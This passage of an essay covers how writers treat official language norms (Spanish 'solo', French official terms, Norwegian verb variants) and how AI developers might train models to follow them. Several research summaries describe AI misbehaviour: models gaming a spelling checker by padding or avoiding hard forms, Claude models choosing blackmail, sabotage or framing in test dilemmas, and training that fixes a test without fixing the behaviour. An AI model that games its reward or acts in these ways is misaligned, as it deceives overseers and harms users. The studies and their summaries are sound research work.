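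Gutiérrez Ordóñez argued against the writers that if a possible ambiguity were enough to justify an accent, Spanish would need many more accents. *Vino de Cariñena* can mean "wine from Cariñena" or "he came from Cariñena", and nobody proposes an accent to separate the two.

In March 2023 the academy approved new wording that left the accent to the writer's judgement where a sentence might be ambiguous. Pérez-Reverte celebrated this as victory in an old battle, but Gutiérrez Ordóñez told the news agency EFE that the added phrase did not change the norm, according to Diario de Los Andes' *El adverbio solo recupera la tilde pero habrá que justificarla*. The academy added that anyone who writes the accent will have to justify it.

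Both accounts are partly right. Writers could already omit the accent, and they still can, but the new wording makes explicit that the writer decides whether a sentence is ambiguous. Diario La Región reports the academy director's concern that writers would feel insecure if the examiner made that decision in schools and university entrance exams, where students lose marks for spelling errors.

So the codified norm now gives the individual's judgement a limited role. In a sentence with no risk of ambiguity, *sólo* is not accepted. In the sentence about Pedro, the writer may choose either spelling. A model would break the rule by always adding the accent, and would override a choice the norm permits by always removing it. When it edits someone else's ambiguous sentence, it should keep the writer's spelling.

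### How often people use official terms

The quarrel over *solo* involved prominent people with firm opinions. Linguists study how ordinary writers treat official decisions by counting how often they use a recommended term compared with its competitors. Most of this work concerns terms meant to replace English words.

Rebeyrolle, Tanguy and Josselin-Leray (2018), in *Laboratoire d'observation de l'usage terminologique*, searched 23 million words, collected in 2001 from public and non-public websites, for 307 recommended French terms from economics and finance, 313 foreign equivalents and 17 terms that the authorities had rejected. They left out words with many meanings, such as *accord*, because a simple search could not separate their financial uses from others. The table gives occurrences per 100,000 words and the recommended terms' share of the total, calculated from those figures.

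| Websites in 2001 | Recommended | Foreign | Rejected | Share recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public bodies, all | 152 | 5 | 2 | 96% |
| Non-public sites, all | 255 | 166 | 2 | 60% |
| Chambers of commerce | 234 | 88 | 0 | 73% |
| *Les Échos*, a business daily | 272 | 191 | 1 | 59% |
| Business schools | 242 | 363 | 0 | 40% |

A second collection, of 30 million words from 2007, showed the same contrast between public bodies and the rest. Rebeyrolle and colleagues conclude that only people who have to follow the recommendations do so. The figures for public bodies fit this well, but it is too strong a conclusion about the others, whose sites still used recommended terms 60 per cent of the time. That 60 per cent doesn't show that anyone was following a recommendation either, because writers may have used many of the French terms before the state endorsed them.

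Some official terms caught on better than others. *Zone euro* was much more common than *euro area* and *euroland*. But *veille économique*, the official term for business intelligence, was less common than *intelligence économique*, which the authorities had rejected. By 2007 the rejected term dominated even on the finance ministry's site, though the counts for this concept were only a few dozen. Requiring people to use a term evidently does not guarantee that they will.

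To find out whether a recommendation has any effect, one has to compare usage before and after it. Berthele searched the Google Books collection of French books published between 1950 and 2008 for 801 pairs of French and English terms from official brochures on sport and telecommunications. Only 181 pairs were usable, and in 350 cases neither word appeared.

For each pair and year he calculated the odds of meeting the French term:

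odds = (French occurrences + 0.5) / (English occurrences + 0.5)

The added halves prevent division by zero. By the end of the period, *logiciel* outnumbered *software* by about 125 to 1, but *scanner* outnumbered *numériseur* by about 175 to 1. Someone who saw only the first pair would conclude that the policy had been very successful.

A statistical model of all the pairs showed a trend towards English over the whole period (coefficient −0.194, standard error 0.059), with no detectable change after the official recommendation (0.080, standard error 0.153). The second estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Berthele also warns that books take time to write and that his model assumes steady change. Some of the French words have other meanings; *arrosage*, an official equivalent of *spamming*, ordinarily means watering the garden. His data do not support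 the claim that recommendations generally work, though they do not prove that recommendations are useless.

Newspapers react faster than books. Zsombok (2016) compared 75 pairs of terms in a general newspaper and a technology newspaper, two years before and two years after each official decision, and found an effect only for *courriel*, which the authorities prescribed in 2003. In *Prescribing French*, Zsombok (2020) followed 54 terms in newspapers from 2000 to 2017, covering three years before and three years after each official decision. Prescription was effective only where writers were already using the term. Conservative papers used more official terms, and technology papers used fewer.

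The popularity of an official French term is hard to credit to the commission that chose it. The commission takes existing usage into account, as it did with *verdissement*, so a term may be popular because writers had already adopted it.

Québec offers a more favourable case for official standards. Saint (2013), in *La terminologie de référence au service de la langue française au Québec*, studied the terms for 15 concepts in computer peripherals on the websites of multinational technology companies. For each term, she calculated its share of all the occurrences of terms for the same concept. She found the official terms largely established. But Québec's language law requires official terms in business communications, so these websites may reflect legal duty as much as preference.

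Twitter users had no such duty. When the French authorities proposed *mot-dièse* for *hashtag* in 2013, 30 per cent of 300 people surveyed said they intended to use it (New Statesman, 2013). *Official new terms in the age of social media* (Zsombok, 2022) examined tweets from 2010 to 2016 and found weak uptake of both *mot-dièse* and the Québec term *mot-clic*, although users in Québec were more willing to adopt the official terms. *Dynamics of prescriptivism and lexical borrowings in Contemporary French* (Zsombok, 2020) also found more prescriptive attitudes in Québec than in France, so the law is probably not the whole explanation.

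### Why people depart from the norm

Counts like these measure how often people use another word, but not why. What a model should do depends heavily on the reason.

Some people do not use the official term because they have never encountered it. Montané March (2015), in *L'avaluació de la implantació de la terminologia catalana*, reviews a study of Catalan terms in fencing, sport climbing and field hockey. Dictionaries and, in some cases, posters and leaflets had publicised TERMCAT's standardised terms at the time of the 1992 Olympics. Using interviews, questionnaires, recordings and written material, the researchers found that uptake was low, but that most of the intended users did not know the official terms or the materials. They also found some goodwill towards standardising Catalan, so the low uptake did not indicate rejection. An assistant can help people who do not know an official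 term by mentioning it once, and developers should not count these people's ratings as evidence that they dislike the term.

Others know the norm and reject it, as Pérez-Reverte did. Telling him about the rule would be pointless, since he belonged to the academy that made it. A model helping such a writer with a novel should follow the writer's decision and stop raising the matter. But it should not apply that decision to other users, because one novelist's considered refusal is no evidence of what a student wants in an exam.

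An apparent disagreement between people's preferences and the official standard may come from a difference in setting. David Carzon, then web editor of the French magazine *Télérama*, told the New Statesman that official communications widely used *courrier électronique* while people preferred *email* in everyday language. The same person could use both terms without changing their mind. A model should find out what the text is for before it chooses a word. Raters who compare two sentences without being told the setting have to imagine one, and they will imagine different ones.

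The remaining cause is that people mistake the form they see most often for the only one the norm accepts. Gutiérrez Ordóñez observes that people learn spelling through years of effort and come to feel it as an absolute truth, which makes the mistake understandable. A Norwegian who reads *hoppet* almost everywhere may honestly report *hoppa* as an error. If that person asks an assistant to correct *hoppa*, it should explain that the norm accepts both forms and offer to change the word anyway. A developer who marked *hoppa* as an error because of the report would teach the model a rule that does not exist.

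Any of these causes could explain why a rater chose *hoppet* over *hoppa*. To tell them apart, one has to ask whether the rater knows that both forms are allowed, and whether the choice would change if the text were a school essay or a letter to a friend. A simple comparison of two answers does not collect this information.

### A rule for deciding

An assistant that serves all these people needs a rule for when to follow the norm over their preferences. In the version below, the assistant takes the steps in order, and disclosure applies throughout.

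1. **Duty.** If a law, an exam or an employer obliges the writer to follow a norm in this text, use a form that the norm accepts. If the user asks for a rejected form, keep the accepted one in the text, explain the duty in a sentence and give the other wording separately.
2. **Request.** If there is no such duty, do what the user explicitly asks, even if the norm rejects the result.
3. **Default.** If the user has not asked for anything in particular, follow the official spelling, leave permitted variants as the writer wrote them, and do not replace the writer's ordinary words with official terms.
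4. **Disclosure.** Tell the user when a duty or a norm they may not know about affects the text. Say whether a form is required, permitted or merely common.

A writer's duty to follow the official standard comes before their request for different wording, because they owe that duty to someone else, such as an examiner or a public employer, and their own preference can't cancel it. The model should also separately supply the wording they asked for, because it may have misjudged the setting. The writer can then use that wording and take responsibility for it.

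The default treats spelling and terms differently because people accept official spelling more widely than official terms. The Danish council observes that nearly everyone follows the official spelling, even those not required to. The French studies show much weaker and less even support for official terms outside the public sector. Readers therefore expect standard spelling in most texts, but many would find a message full of official replacement terms odd.

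An assistant that comments on every loanword soon becomes tiresome. One short note per term is enough, and none is needed when the choice makes no difference to the text. The rule also doesn't cover texts that a model writes from scratch, because there is no earlier choice to preserve. Developers still have to decide how the model should choose between *hoppa* and *hoppet* in those texts.

#### A school text

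A Spanish student asks an assistant to correct a practice essay for a university entrance exam. The essay contains *Sólo necesito un lápiz* ("I only need a pencil") and *Pedro estuvo sólo en el café una hora*. Examiners deduct marks for spelling, so the first step applies.

The assistant removes the accent from the sentence about the pencil, which isn't really ambiguous, and explains why. It leaves the accent in the sentence about Pedro, because the student may reasonably judge that sentence ambiguous, and adds that the student should be ready to justify it. It can also suggest *solamente*, which means "only" and avoids the problem.

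Suppose the student replies that a favourite novelist always writes *sólo*. The assistant leaves the essay as it is, reminds the student about the marks, and gives the accented version of the pencil sentence separately. If the student were writing a short story for friends, the assistant would use the accent as requested.

#### A private message

A woman in France asks the assistant to make a message to a friend sound warmer. The message says she will put a document through the *scanner* and send it by *email*. She has no duty to use official terms and has not asked for them, so the assistant changes the tone and keeps both words. It does not need to mention the official terms, *numériseur* and *courriel*.

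If she asks for the official words, the model should use them. It might add that *numériseur* is rare and may puzzle a friend. Usage counts are helpful here because they suggest which words her reader is likely to know, but she still decides which to use.

#### A public notice

An official at a French tax office asks an AI assistant for a notice warning the public about *phishing*. The assistant uses the official French term, *hameçonnage*, because the tax office is a state service and has to use it. For *Linguistic Preservation in the Digital Age*, Zubková and Lazar included this term in a survey of 68 French-speaking computing students.

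The official objects that everyone says *phishing*. The duty to use *hameçonnage* remains, but a warning is useless to people who do not understand it, and the Catalan study shows how poorly official terms can reach the public. The assistant can keep *hameçonnage* and explain it in plain French as messages that imitate a bank or a tax office to steal passwords. It can also supply a version with *phishing* in brackets after the official term, and leave the official to check whether the office allows this. A private bank posting the same warning would have no duty to use *hameçonnage*, so the assistant would write whichever word the bank asked for.

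## Turning a codified norm into a training target

To write *hameçonnage* in a tax office's notice but keep *phishing* in a private message, a model needs the official term and some way to recognise where it applies. Developers can train both into the model, supply them while it writes, or restrict what it can write. In each case, they first have to put the norm into a form a program can use.

### Sets and rankings

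A program can use a codified norm to look up the set of accepted forms for a slot in a text, such as the past tense of *hoppe*, in a given written standard on a given date.

| Slot | Written standard | Date | Accepted forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| past tense of *hoppe* | bokmål | today | *hoppa*, *hoppet* |
| past tense of *hoppe* | nynorsk | today | *hoppa* |
| past tense of *svare* | bokmål | 2004 | *svara*, *svarte* |
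| past tense of *svare* | bokmål | today | *svarte* |

For a French technical term, the lookup also needs the concept and the kind of text. For any norm, it must be able to return "not covered".

A reward model instead returns a number for each form. Suppose it scores *hoppet* 2.2 points above *hoppa*, and *svara* 0.8 points above *svarte*. Nobody could tell from these scores that *hoppa* is a permitted variant or that *svarte* is the only correct form in its pair.

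A ranking can represent a set of accepted forms if they all tie at the top and everything else scores far lower. But raters' comparisons produce a tie only when the raters happen to split evenly. Some rules also can't be expressed as scores for single words. Under the nynorsk rule against mixing infinitive endings, for example, the accepted set consists of whole texts that use either -a or -e throughout.

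### What reward training does to *hoppa*

How far reward training changes a model depends partly on the penalty for moving away from the *base model*, meaning the model as it was before this stage. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2026), in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, state the goal in the standard way. Training looks for the probabilities p(y) that maximise

average of r(y) − β × D(p, p_base), where D(p, p_base) = Σ p(y) · ln(p(y) / p_base(y))

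Here y is an answer, r(y) is its reward and p_base(y) is the probability that the base model would write it. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. The number β sets the price of moving away. (It has nothing to do with the β for a chooser's reliability in Boltzmann rationality.) The best possible p is

p(y) = p_base(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

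where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, call the right-hand side p\*. Rearranging it gives r(y) = β · ln(p\*(y)/p_base(y)) + β · ln Z, and putting that into the goal turns the goal into β · ln Z − β × D(p, p\*). Only the last term depends on p. It is smallest when D is zero, which happens only when p equals p\*.

For two competing forms, a and b, the formula becomes a statement about odds:

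p(a)/p(b) = p_base(a)/p_base(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

In an invented example, the base model writes *hoppet* 80 per cent of the time and *hoppa* 20 per cent, which is odds of 4 to 1. If 90 per cent of raters prefer *hoppet*, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of ln 9, or about 2.2. With β at 1, training multiplies the odds by 9, to 36 to 1, and the share of *hoppet* rises to about 97 per cent. With β at 0.5, it multiplies them by 9 squared, to 324 to 1, and the share rises to 99.7 per cent. *Hoppa* then falls from one case in five to one in 325, although one rater in ten preferred it and the norm favours neither form.

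With equal rewards, the share would have stayed at 80 per cent. So a reward that treats the permitted forms equally, as the norm does, preserves the mix the base model learned from usage. A developer who wanted an even split could give *hoppa* a bonus of β · ln 4, about 0.7 when β is 0.5, but the norm doesn't specify how often each form should appear. When a model writes a text from scratch, a sensible policy is to follow the forms in the user's writing, if there is any, and otherwise to keep the base model's mix. The model then reproduces the narrowing already present in published text without adding to it.

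Even that takes some care, because the way a system picks words can narrow the mix without any reward. Many systems sample at a "temperature" below 1, which makes likely words even more likely. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, so 4 to 1 becomes 16 to 1 and *hoppet* rises from 80 to 94 per cent. A system that always picks the most likely word would never write *hoppa*.

The calculation is an idealisation, because real answers differ in many ways at once, raters rarely notice a verb ending, and training stops before it reaches the optimum. Still, Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, give some reason to think the effect persists in practice. They had Meta's Llama 3.2 continue 9,853 abstracts from medical papers, using one version from before the stage that includes preference training and one from after. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 occurrences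 per million words, and "firstly" from 2.4 to 119.2. The later version used 814 words significantly more often than the earlier one, and 813 of those more often than the human writers had.

Juzek and Ward then tested whether raters prefer such words. They made 30 pairs of abstracts, matched for length, in which one version had many of the overused words and the other had few. They recruited 400 participants, mostly in Africa because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. After they dropped nearly half the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, 4,039 ratings remained. Raters preferred the version with more of these words 52.4 per cent of the time.

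That is a reward gap of about 0.1, which no individual rater would notice. At β = 1 it raises the odds by a tenth, but at β = 0.05 it raises them nearly sevenfold. The experiment makes the mechanism credible, but it can't account for the whole rise of "nuanced", because each pair differed in several words and the two Llama versions differ in more than preference training. All of these words are ordinary English, so a check for errors wouldn't flag any of them.

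### How large a penalty a rejected form needs

Suppose the base model writes *svara* and *svarte* equally often, and 70 per cent of raters prefer *svara*, which the bokmål norm rejects. The reward gap between the two forms is ln(70/30), about 0.85. With β at 0.5, training on the raters' choices alone raises *svara* to 84 per cent.

A developer can subtract a penalty c from the reward whenever the rejected form appears. If the base model is evenly split, the penalty that holds the form to a share s is

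c = reward gap + β · ln((1 − s)/s)

Reducing the share to 1 per cent requires a penalty of 0.85 + 0.5 × 4.60, or about 3.1 reward units, of which the first 0.85 only cancels the raters' preference. Reducing it to 0.1 per cent requires 4.3 units. Each further tenfold reduction requires another 1.15, so no finite penalty brings the share to zero.

The right penalty also differs from word to word. If 95 per cent of raters liked some other rejected form, the same 3.1 units would leave it at about 40 per cent. A single very large penalty could cover every word, but it would make false alarms more harmful. At β = 0.5, a penalty of 3.1 already cuts a form's odds by a factor of about 500, even when the form is a correct new compound missing from the checker's list.

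### Fine-tuning on conforming text

The simplest way to teach a model a norm is to collect texts that follow it and continue training the model on them. This method, called supervised fine-tuning, raises the probability of the word that comes next at each point in a text. It needs no raters, and it can teach a model words that rarely appeared in its earlier training data, such as a term that the *Journal officiel* published last month.

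The method copies frequencies along with forms. If every text in Helset's collection followed the norm, a model that imitated them perfectly would write *hoppa* 1.4 per cent of the time. It also could not distinguish *hoppa* from an equally rare misspelling, because conforming text shows which forms people use but doesn't mark the others as permitted or rejected. A developer can replace *hoppet* with *hoppa* in some of the texts, since they conform either way. Swapping whole groups of related forms together would be better, because otherwise the model will learn combinations that few Norwegians write, even if the norm allows them.

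Training data is also scarce for smaller languages. Native speakers have written few Norwegian conversations for training assistants, so developers often use machine translations from English. Samuel and colleagues at the University of Oslo studied how training on these translations affects a model's bokmål.

They started from NorMistral, a model already trained extensively on Norwegian text, and used 1,000 English conversations to teach it how to answer requests. They then trained two copies of it. One learned directly from answers that a translation model had put into Norwegian. The other learned by *on-policy* reinforcement, training only on answers it had written itself. At each step it received 128 prompts and wrote eight answers to each. A judge model, Mistral Nemo, scored every answer out of ten using an English reference answer. Training then made an answer more likely if it scored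 above the average of the eight answers to the same prompt.

Five native speakers compared how fluently both copies and Mistral Nemo itself answered 100 prompts. This made 300 pairs of answers, and each speaker spent 15 to 20 hours on the task. The table gives the share of comparisons each model won, counting a tie as half a win.

| | against on-policy | against translated | against Mistral Nemo |
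|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy copy | – | 67.5% | 91.8% |
| Copy trained on translations | 32.5% | – | 87.5% |
| Mistral Nemo, the judge | 8.2% | 12.5% | – |

The model trained on-policy was far more fluent than its judge. Samuel and colleagues repeated the training with eight different judges and found almost no correlation (0.067) between a judge's fluency and that of the model trained with it, as measured by an automatic scorer. One judge scored 39 for its own Norwegian, yet the model trained with it scored 93. They attribute this to the model having learned good Norwegian beforehand and never seeing any bad Norwegian to copy. Even a small amount of bad Norwegian reduced fluency. When they translated the 1,000 English conversations into Norwegian first, the final score dropped from 94.2 to 91.0.

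This suggests that a judge can reward one quality without making another worse, which is good news for anyone who wants to train on a norm. But the experiment did not test conformity to one. The annotation guidelines, which Samuel and colleagues' 2025 preprint prints in full, define fluent text as text that reads as if a native speaker wrote it. They overlap somewhat with the norm, since annotators had to look for spelling mistakes, wrong agreement and a mixture of bokmål and nynorsk. But annotators also had to mark down phrases translated too literally from English, such as *gjøre en forskjell* ("make a difference"), which official spelling does not cover. The guidelines include no instruction to look anything up. A native speaker who writes *svara* every day could find it perfectly fluent, and another could find *hoppa* slightly off.

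The judge's instructions covered correctness, style, safety, reasoning and length, and capped the score of an answer in English at two out of ten, but did not mention the dictionary. Samuel and colleagues note that this kind of training preserves fluency but can't suddenly create it, at least when the reward does not target it. The same is probably true of conformity to the norm. If the base model writes *svara*, nothing in such a reward would discourage it.

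### Preference pairs labelled by the norm

Developers can keep preference-training methods but take the labels from a dictionary instead of individual raters. They copy a sentence, change one word form, and mark the version that follows the dictionary as preferred. For example, a sentence with *svarte* is always preferred to the same sentence with *svara*. Developers can use these pairs unchanged in direct preference optimisation or fit a reward model to them.

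When the norm permits two variants, such as *hoppa* and *hoppet*, they should tie. A developer can record half the comparisons each way, and the Bradley-Terry formula then gives both the same reward. Without these ties in the data, a reward model trained to prefer *svarte* to *svara* and *bakte* to *baka* may well learn to score past tenses in -a lower in general, including *hoppa*.

Training pairs can show where a norm applies through the text surrounding the term. For example, one pair might rank *instruction générative* above *prompt* in a ministerial circular, while another ranks them equally in a newspaper article. Without both kinds of pair, the training data doesn't show that the preference for the official term depends on the setting.

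These labels usually have to outweigh ordinary ratings. In the earlier example, 70 per cent of raters prefer *svara*. If the developer has 100 of their comparisons and β = 0.5, it would need about 670 dictionary-labelled pairs on this one verb to hold *svara* to 1 per cent, because the pooled data must favour *svarte* by about ten to one. Removing rated pairs that differ only in a form the norm covers would take less work. Such pairs are rare in practice, however, and when two answers differ in many ways, the developer cannot cleanly separate the raters' taste in verb endings from their other preferences.

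Using the dictionary as the only source creates the opposite problem. When *svarte* wins every comparison, the formula always fits better with a larger gap between the two rewards. Developers then have to cap the gap or stop training early, so the size of the reward reflects that decision rather than how serious the error is.

### Checkers as a source of reward

An automatic checker can score text that nobody has rated. The model writes an answer, the checker counts the forms that the norm rejects, and training subtracts a penalty from the answer's score for each one. Developers already train models to program in much the same way, by running the code against tests. A spelling norm seems to suit this method because one can look up whether a form is accepted.

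The first difficulty is the quality of the checker. A model trained on the output of any of the seven products that Språkrådet tested would learn that product's mistakes. A checker built on the official word list would do better with *hoppa*, but it would still examine words one at a time. It would miss two errors that the fluency guidelines give as examples. *Kaffe kopp* should be the single word *kaffekopp*, "coffee cup", but both halves are in any dictionary. In *skrivemappa din*, "your writing folder", the noun has a feminine ending but the possessive is masculine.

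On-policy training is also limited because it can reward only what the model writes. If the model uses *hoppa* 1.4 per cent of the time and writes eight answers that each need the verb once, there is an 89 per cent chance that none of them contains it. For a newly coined official term that the model has never produced, the chance is practically 100 per cent, so a reward for that term will have no effect until the developer introduces it by other means.

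Samuel and colleagues, like many developers, subtract the average of the eight scores from each score and divide the result by the scores' standard deviation. If seven answers pass the checker and one fails, the failing one ends up at about −2.5 and the others at about +0.35, whether the penalty was 1 unit or 100. The size of the penalty therefore matters only relative to whatever else the reward measures.

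A model can also game the reward, raising its score without doing what the developer wanted. Samuel and colleagues warn that a large model can find shortcuts in a reward model very quickly. If a spelling checker penalizes each error, a short answer is safer than a long one. If the penalty is per hundred words, a model that makes two errors in a hundred words can halve its penalty by adding another hundred words of error-free padding. A model can also avoid the past tense of difficult verbs, or replace a technical term with a vague everyday word that no list covers. These shortcuts all increase conformity but make the text worse, so a checker should not be the only reward, and the developer should also count how often the model attempts the difficult forms.

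Rewards can also affect texts they were not meant for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a reward that favoured words for mythical creatures, which was used to train an optional personality called "Nerdy". According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses and 66.7 per cent of the mentions, so a third of them appeared elsewhere. Some of those may have come from users asking about goblins, but OpenAI also found that the habit had spread. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* quotes OpenAI's explanation that later training can reinforce a rewarded tic, especially when developers reuse the outputs as training data. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training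 and had the habit too.

With *courriel* in place of "goblin", this becomes a problem of scope. A model rewarded for using official terms in circulars might also use them in private messages. Developers who use such a reward should include private messages in the training and penalise the model for replacing words there without being asked.

It is hard to tell from good output alone whether a model is following the norm or the checker. An OpenAI post about programming style describes a way to distinguish the two. If developers train a model to believe that its grader likes a certain construction, and the model then uses that construction more, the model may be trying to please the grader or may have inferred that users like it too. So the researchers make the grader's preferences conflict with those of another authority, such as the user or the developer, and observe which one the model follows.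 This design would transfer easily to codified norms. One could give a model documents saying that its checker marks *hoppa* as wrong but that Språkrådet accepts it, and then ask the model to proofread a text for a school.

### Entries supplied at run time

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and put the relevant dictionary or term entries into the prompt. A program searches the user's text for words that have entries and adds those entries to the request. Of the methods described so far, only this one gives the model the date, the scope and the note about discouraged words along with the form. When a board changes a term, the developer updates a database instead of retraining the model.

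Most research on this comes from translation, where companies have long wanted their own terms in the output. WMT, an annual machine translation conference, runs a shared task in which systems receive a text and a list of terms they should use. In 2025 the systems translated from English into German, Spanish and Russian. *It Takes Two* (2025), which describes one of the entries, divides earlier work into methods that apply the terms while the model translates and methods that build them into its training data.

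It also points out that using a term list takes more than swapping words, especially in languages with rich inflection. A German list gives *neuronales Netz* for "neural network", but "the weights of the neural network" is *die Gewichte des neuronalen Netzes*, where both words have different endings. A program that inserts the listed form here produces ungrammatical German, and one that searches the output for that form marks a correct translation as wrong. Lists that include every inflected form, like the Danish council's, avoid this problem, but French term records leave the endings to the model.

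Retrieval can also fail when the program fetches *transformateur*, the electrical device, for a text about language models, or an entry that a later one has replaced. *Exposing the Cracks* (2025) tested how misleading context affects translation by language models, mainly with idioms. It found a similar trend for terminology, using 200 examples in each of three language pairs from the 2023 shared task. In the idiom tests, noisy context also significantly affected Claude Sonnet 4, a strong commercial model of the time. So a model that is good at using correct entries is not necessarily good at ignoring wrong ones. Each entry should come with its definition and domain, and the prompt should let the model reject an entry whose definition doesn't fit.

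### Constrained decoding

Unlike these methods, *constrained decoding* can guarantee compliance, at least for individual strings. A language model writes in small pieces, often parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. A separate program removes some of those pieces before the system chooses one, or forces the system to include a required term somewhere. A rejected form then has a probability of exactly zero, which no finite penalty could achieve. The method needs only a list of strings and access to the model's probabilities.

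If the program blocks only rejected forms, the relative odds of *hoppa* and *hoppet* at that point stay as the model had them. But it is difficult to block a rejected form without also blocking valid words. A program that forbids the letters *svara* also forbids *svaralternativ*, "answer option", a valid compound. To avoid that, it has to wait until the word ends, when the model has already written *svara*. The program must then either go back and try again or forbid the space that would end the word. If it forbids the space, the model may continue into a compound that makes no sense in the sentence. Going back is the better choice, though it takes more computing time.

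*Lingua Custodi's participation at the WMT 2025 Terminology shared task* (2025) similarly finds that methods that impose terms without training usually satisfy most of the constraints, but take a lot of computation and sometimes translate poorly because they force the term in even when it doesn't suit the sentence. It describes an alternative in which terms are marked in the training data, so that the model learns to work them into the sentence. This improves the grammar but doesn't guarantee that the terms will appear.

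Strict blocking also conflicts with the writer's freedom to depart from the norm. The model can't write *svara* for a novelist who wants a character to write it, or explain to a teacher why *svara* is wrong, since the explanation has to mention the word. For most uses it is better to let the model write freely, check the result, and ask the model to revise where the checker finds a problem. If the form was deliberate, the model can then explain that.

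### Teaching the reasons

So far the training methods have all used examples of correct behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared that approach with training on the principles behind the behaviour. The subject was ethics, and the norm was the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models. It states how Claude should act and why, so it is a codified norm, though a company wrote it for its own product.

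The researchers tested older Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which a model could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant always behaved well lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. The researchers then generated the same kind of examples with an added instruction that encouraged the assistant to reason about its values, and removed the instruction before training. Training on these examples lowered the rate to about 3 per cent. The assistant did the right thing in both sets of examples, so the improvement came from the reasoning it gave.

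In a quite different set of examples, a user facing a dilemma asks for advice, and the assistant answers in line with the constitution. Three million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read) of these examples matched the best result from test-like cases, which had taken about 28 times as much data. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated audit. Training on test-like cases reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on audits that the training had not targeted. This is dangerous because developers can no longer tell from the test that the problem remains. The quality of the examples also mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer against the relevant part of the constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent instead of about 1.

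Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well, none of which described the blackmail test. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, and the benefit persisted after later reinforcement learning. Models learned the content of the constitution better from documents than from the same material written as questions and answers. Models that recalled the constitution more accurately also tended to behave better, which is some evidence that they had not merely memorised it.

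The advice data seems to have been an unusually good case, and developers should not count on repeating it. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and mid-sized Claude models, and they say they don't fully understand why documents work better than chats. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a negative result for a related method. Documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect mostly disappeared after the model's later training in reasoning. In more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents portrayed aligned or misaligned AI. Lindsey (2026), writing for a team at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow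 contexts.

Some parts of a language norm rest on principles that a model can apply to new cases, just as a reader who understands why blackmail is wrong can recognise a kind of blackmail they have never seen. Examples are the equal status of permitted variants and the Académie's objection that *sexualité chimique* was too broad. Other parts can't be deduced from a principle. Someone who understands why bokmål has two past tenses still couldn't work out that *svare* lost one of them in 2005 and *hoppe* did not, so a model has to learn the list of twelve verbs or look it up.

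This suggests training the model on documents and worked examples that explain the general principles, and supplying the lists at run time. One could test the idea on Norwegian verbs by training one copy of a model on corrected sentences and another on an explanation of equal status plus fewer corrected sentences, keeping some verbs out of both sets. Each copy would then get a text containing *hoppa* and *svara*, along with the dictionary entries, to see whether it corrects *svara* and leaves *hoppa* alone. The verbs kept out of training would matter most, because a copy that had only learned particular corrections could judge them only by how frequent their forms are.

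## Measuring whether a model follows the norm

Språkrådet already runs a version of the *svara* and *hoppa* test on commercial spelling checkers. It gives them one text full of errors and another full of rare but permitted forms, and counts what they mark in each. Språkrådet designed the test around a law for schools and decides what counts as a pass based on how it interprets that law.

### An absolute requirement

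Section 15-4 of the Norwegian Education Act, in force since 1 August 2024, requires schools to use writing programs that support both bokmål and nynorsk and follow official spelling. This duty does not apply to Microsoft or Google. The section also allows schools to use only word lists and dictionaries that the council has approved, but writing programs need no approval.

Neither the act nor its preparatory documents specify how well a program must work. Språkrådet reads "follows official spelling" as an absolute requirement. A checker must mark every error in spelling, inflection, punctuation, capital letters and compound words, and it must not mark any form the norm accepts, however unusual. At least one of its suggestions for each error must be correct. Språkrådet reads "support both" as requiring the program to work equally well in the two written standards.

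When the council assesses a dictionary for school use, it objects to every error it finds and expects the publisher to correct them all. It sees no reason to demand less of a writing program, because pupils seem to be replacing the dictionary with the program as their authority on spelling (Språkrådet, 2025).

Perhaps no tool can ever meet this standard. An editor can check every entry in a dictionary, but a spelling checker has to deal with sentences nobody has written before, so no finite test could prove that it never fails. Some mistakes also can't be detected from the text because the result is a correct sentence, as when a pupil means "the cats slept" but types *katten sov*, "the cat slept".

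This objection is much stronger against the duty to find every error than against the duty to leave correct words alone. A program can look up *botnen*, a rare form of "the bottom", in the official dictionary and confirm that it is allowed. But the two duties sometimes conflict. To catch a split compound such as *gull medaljer* for *gullmedaljer* ("gold medals"), a checker has to mark two words that are each correct on their own. Finding such errors will therefore cause some false alarms, but it doesn't require marking *botnen* in an ordinary sentence.

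A more workable rule would forbid programs from marking listed forms as errors when they fit the sentence, and would require programs to meet a measured threshold for finding errors. On the council's reading, every school that uses one of the tested programs is breaking the law. The law doesn't help schools choose the least bad program, though the council's scores give some help.

### Errors and traps

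In early 2026 the council tested the checkers in seven products. Three of them, Microsoft Word, Google Docs and Apple Pages, together have about 90 per cent of the Norwegian school market. The others were Writer, from the free office suite LibreOffice; IntoWords, a reading and writing aid; Skoleskrift, a Swedish writing app for Apple devices; and Korrektoren, a Norwegian proofreading tool that its developer had not yet released.

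Text A has about 200 words, with 36 planted errors in the bokmål version and 37 in the nynorsk version. They include *ifjor* for *i fjor* ("last year") and *og* ("and") where the sentence needs *å* ("to"). A few, such as wrong prepositions, fall outside official spelling, but the council included them because most people would regard them as errors. It left out the mixing of -a and -e infinitives in nynorsk, although this breaks the spelling norm, because no checker had ever caught it. This omission raises the new nynorsk scores relative to older ones.

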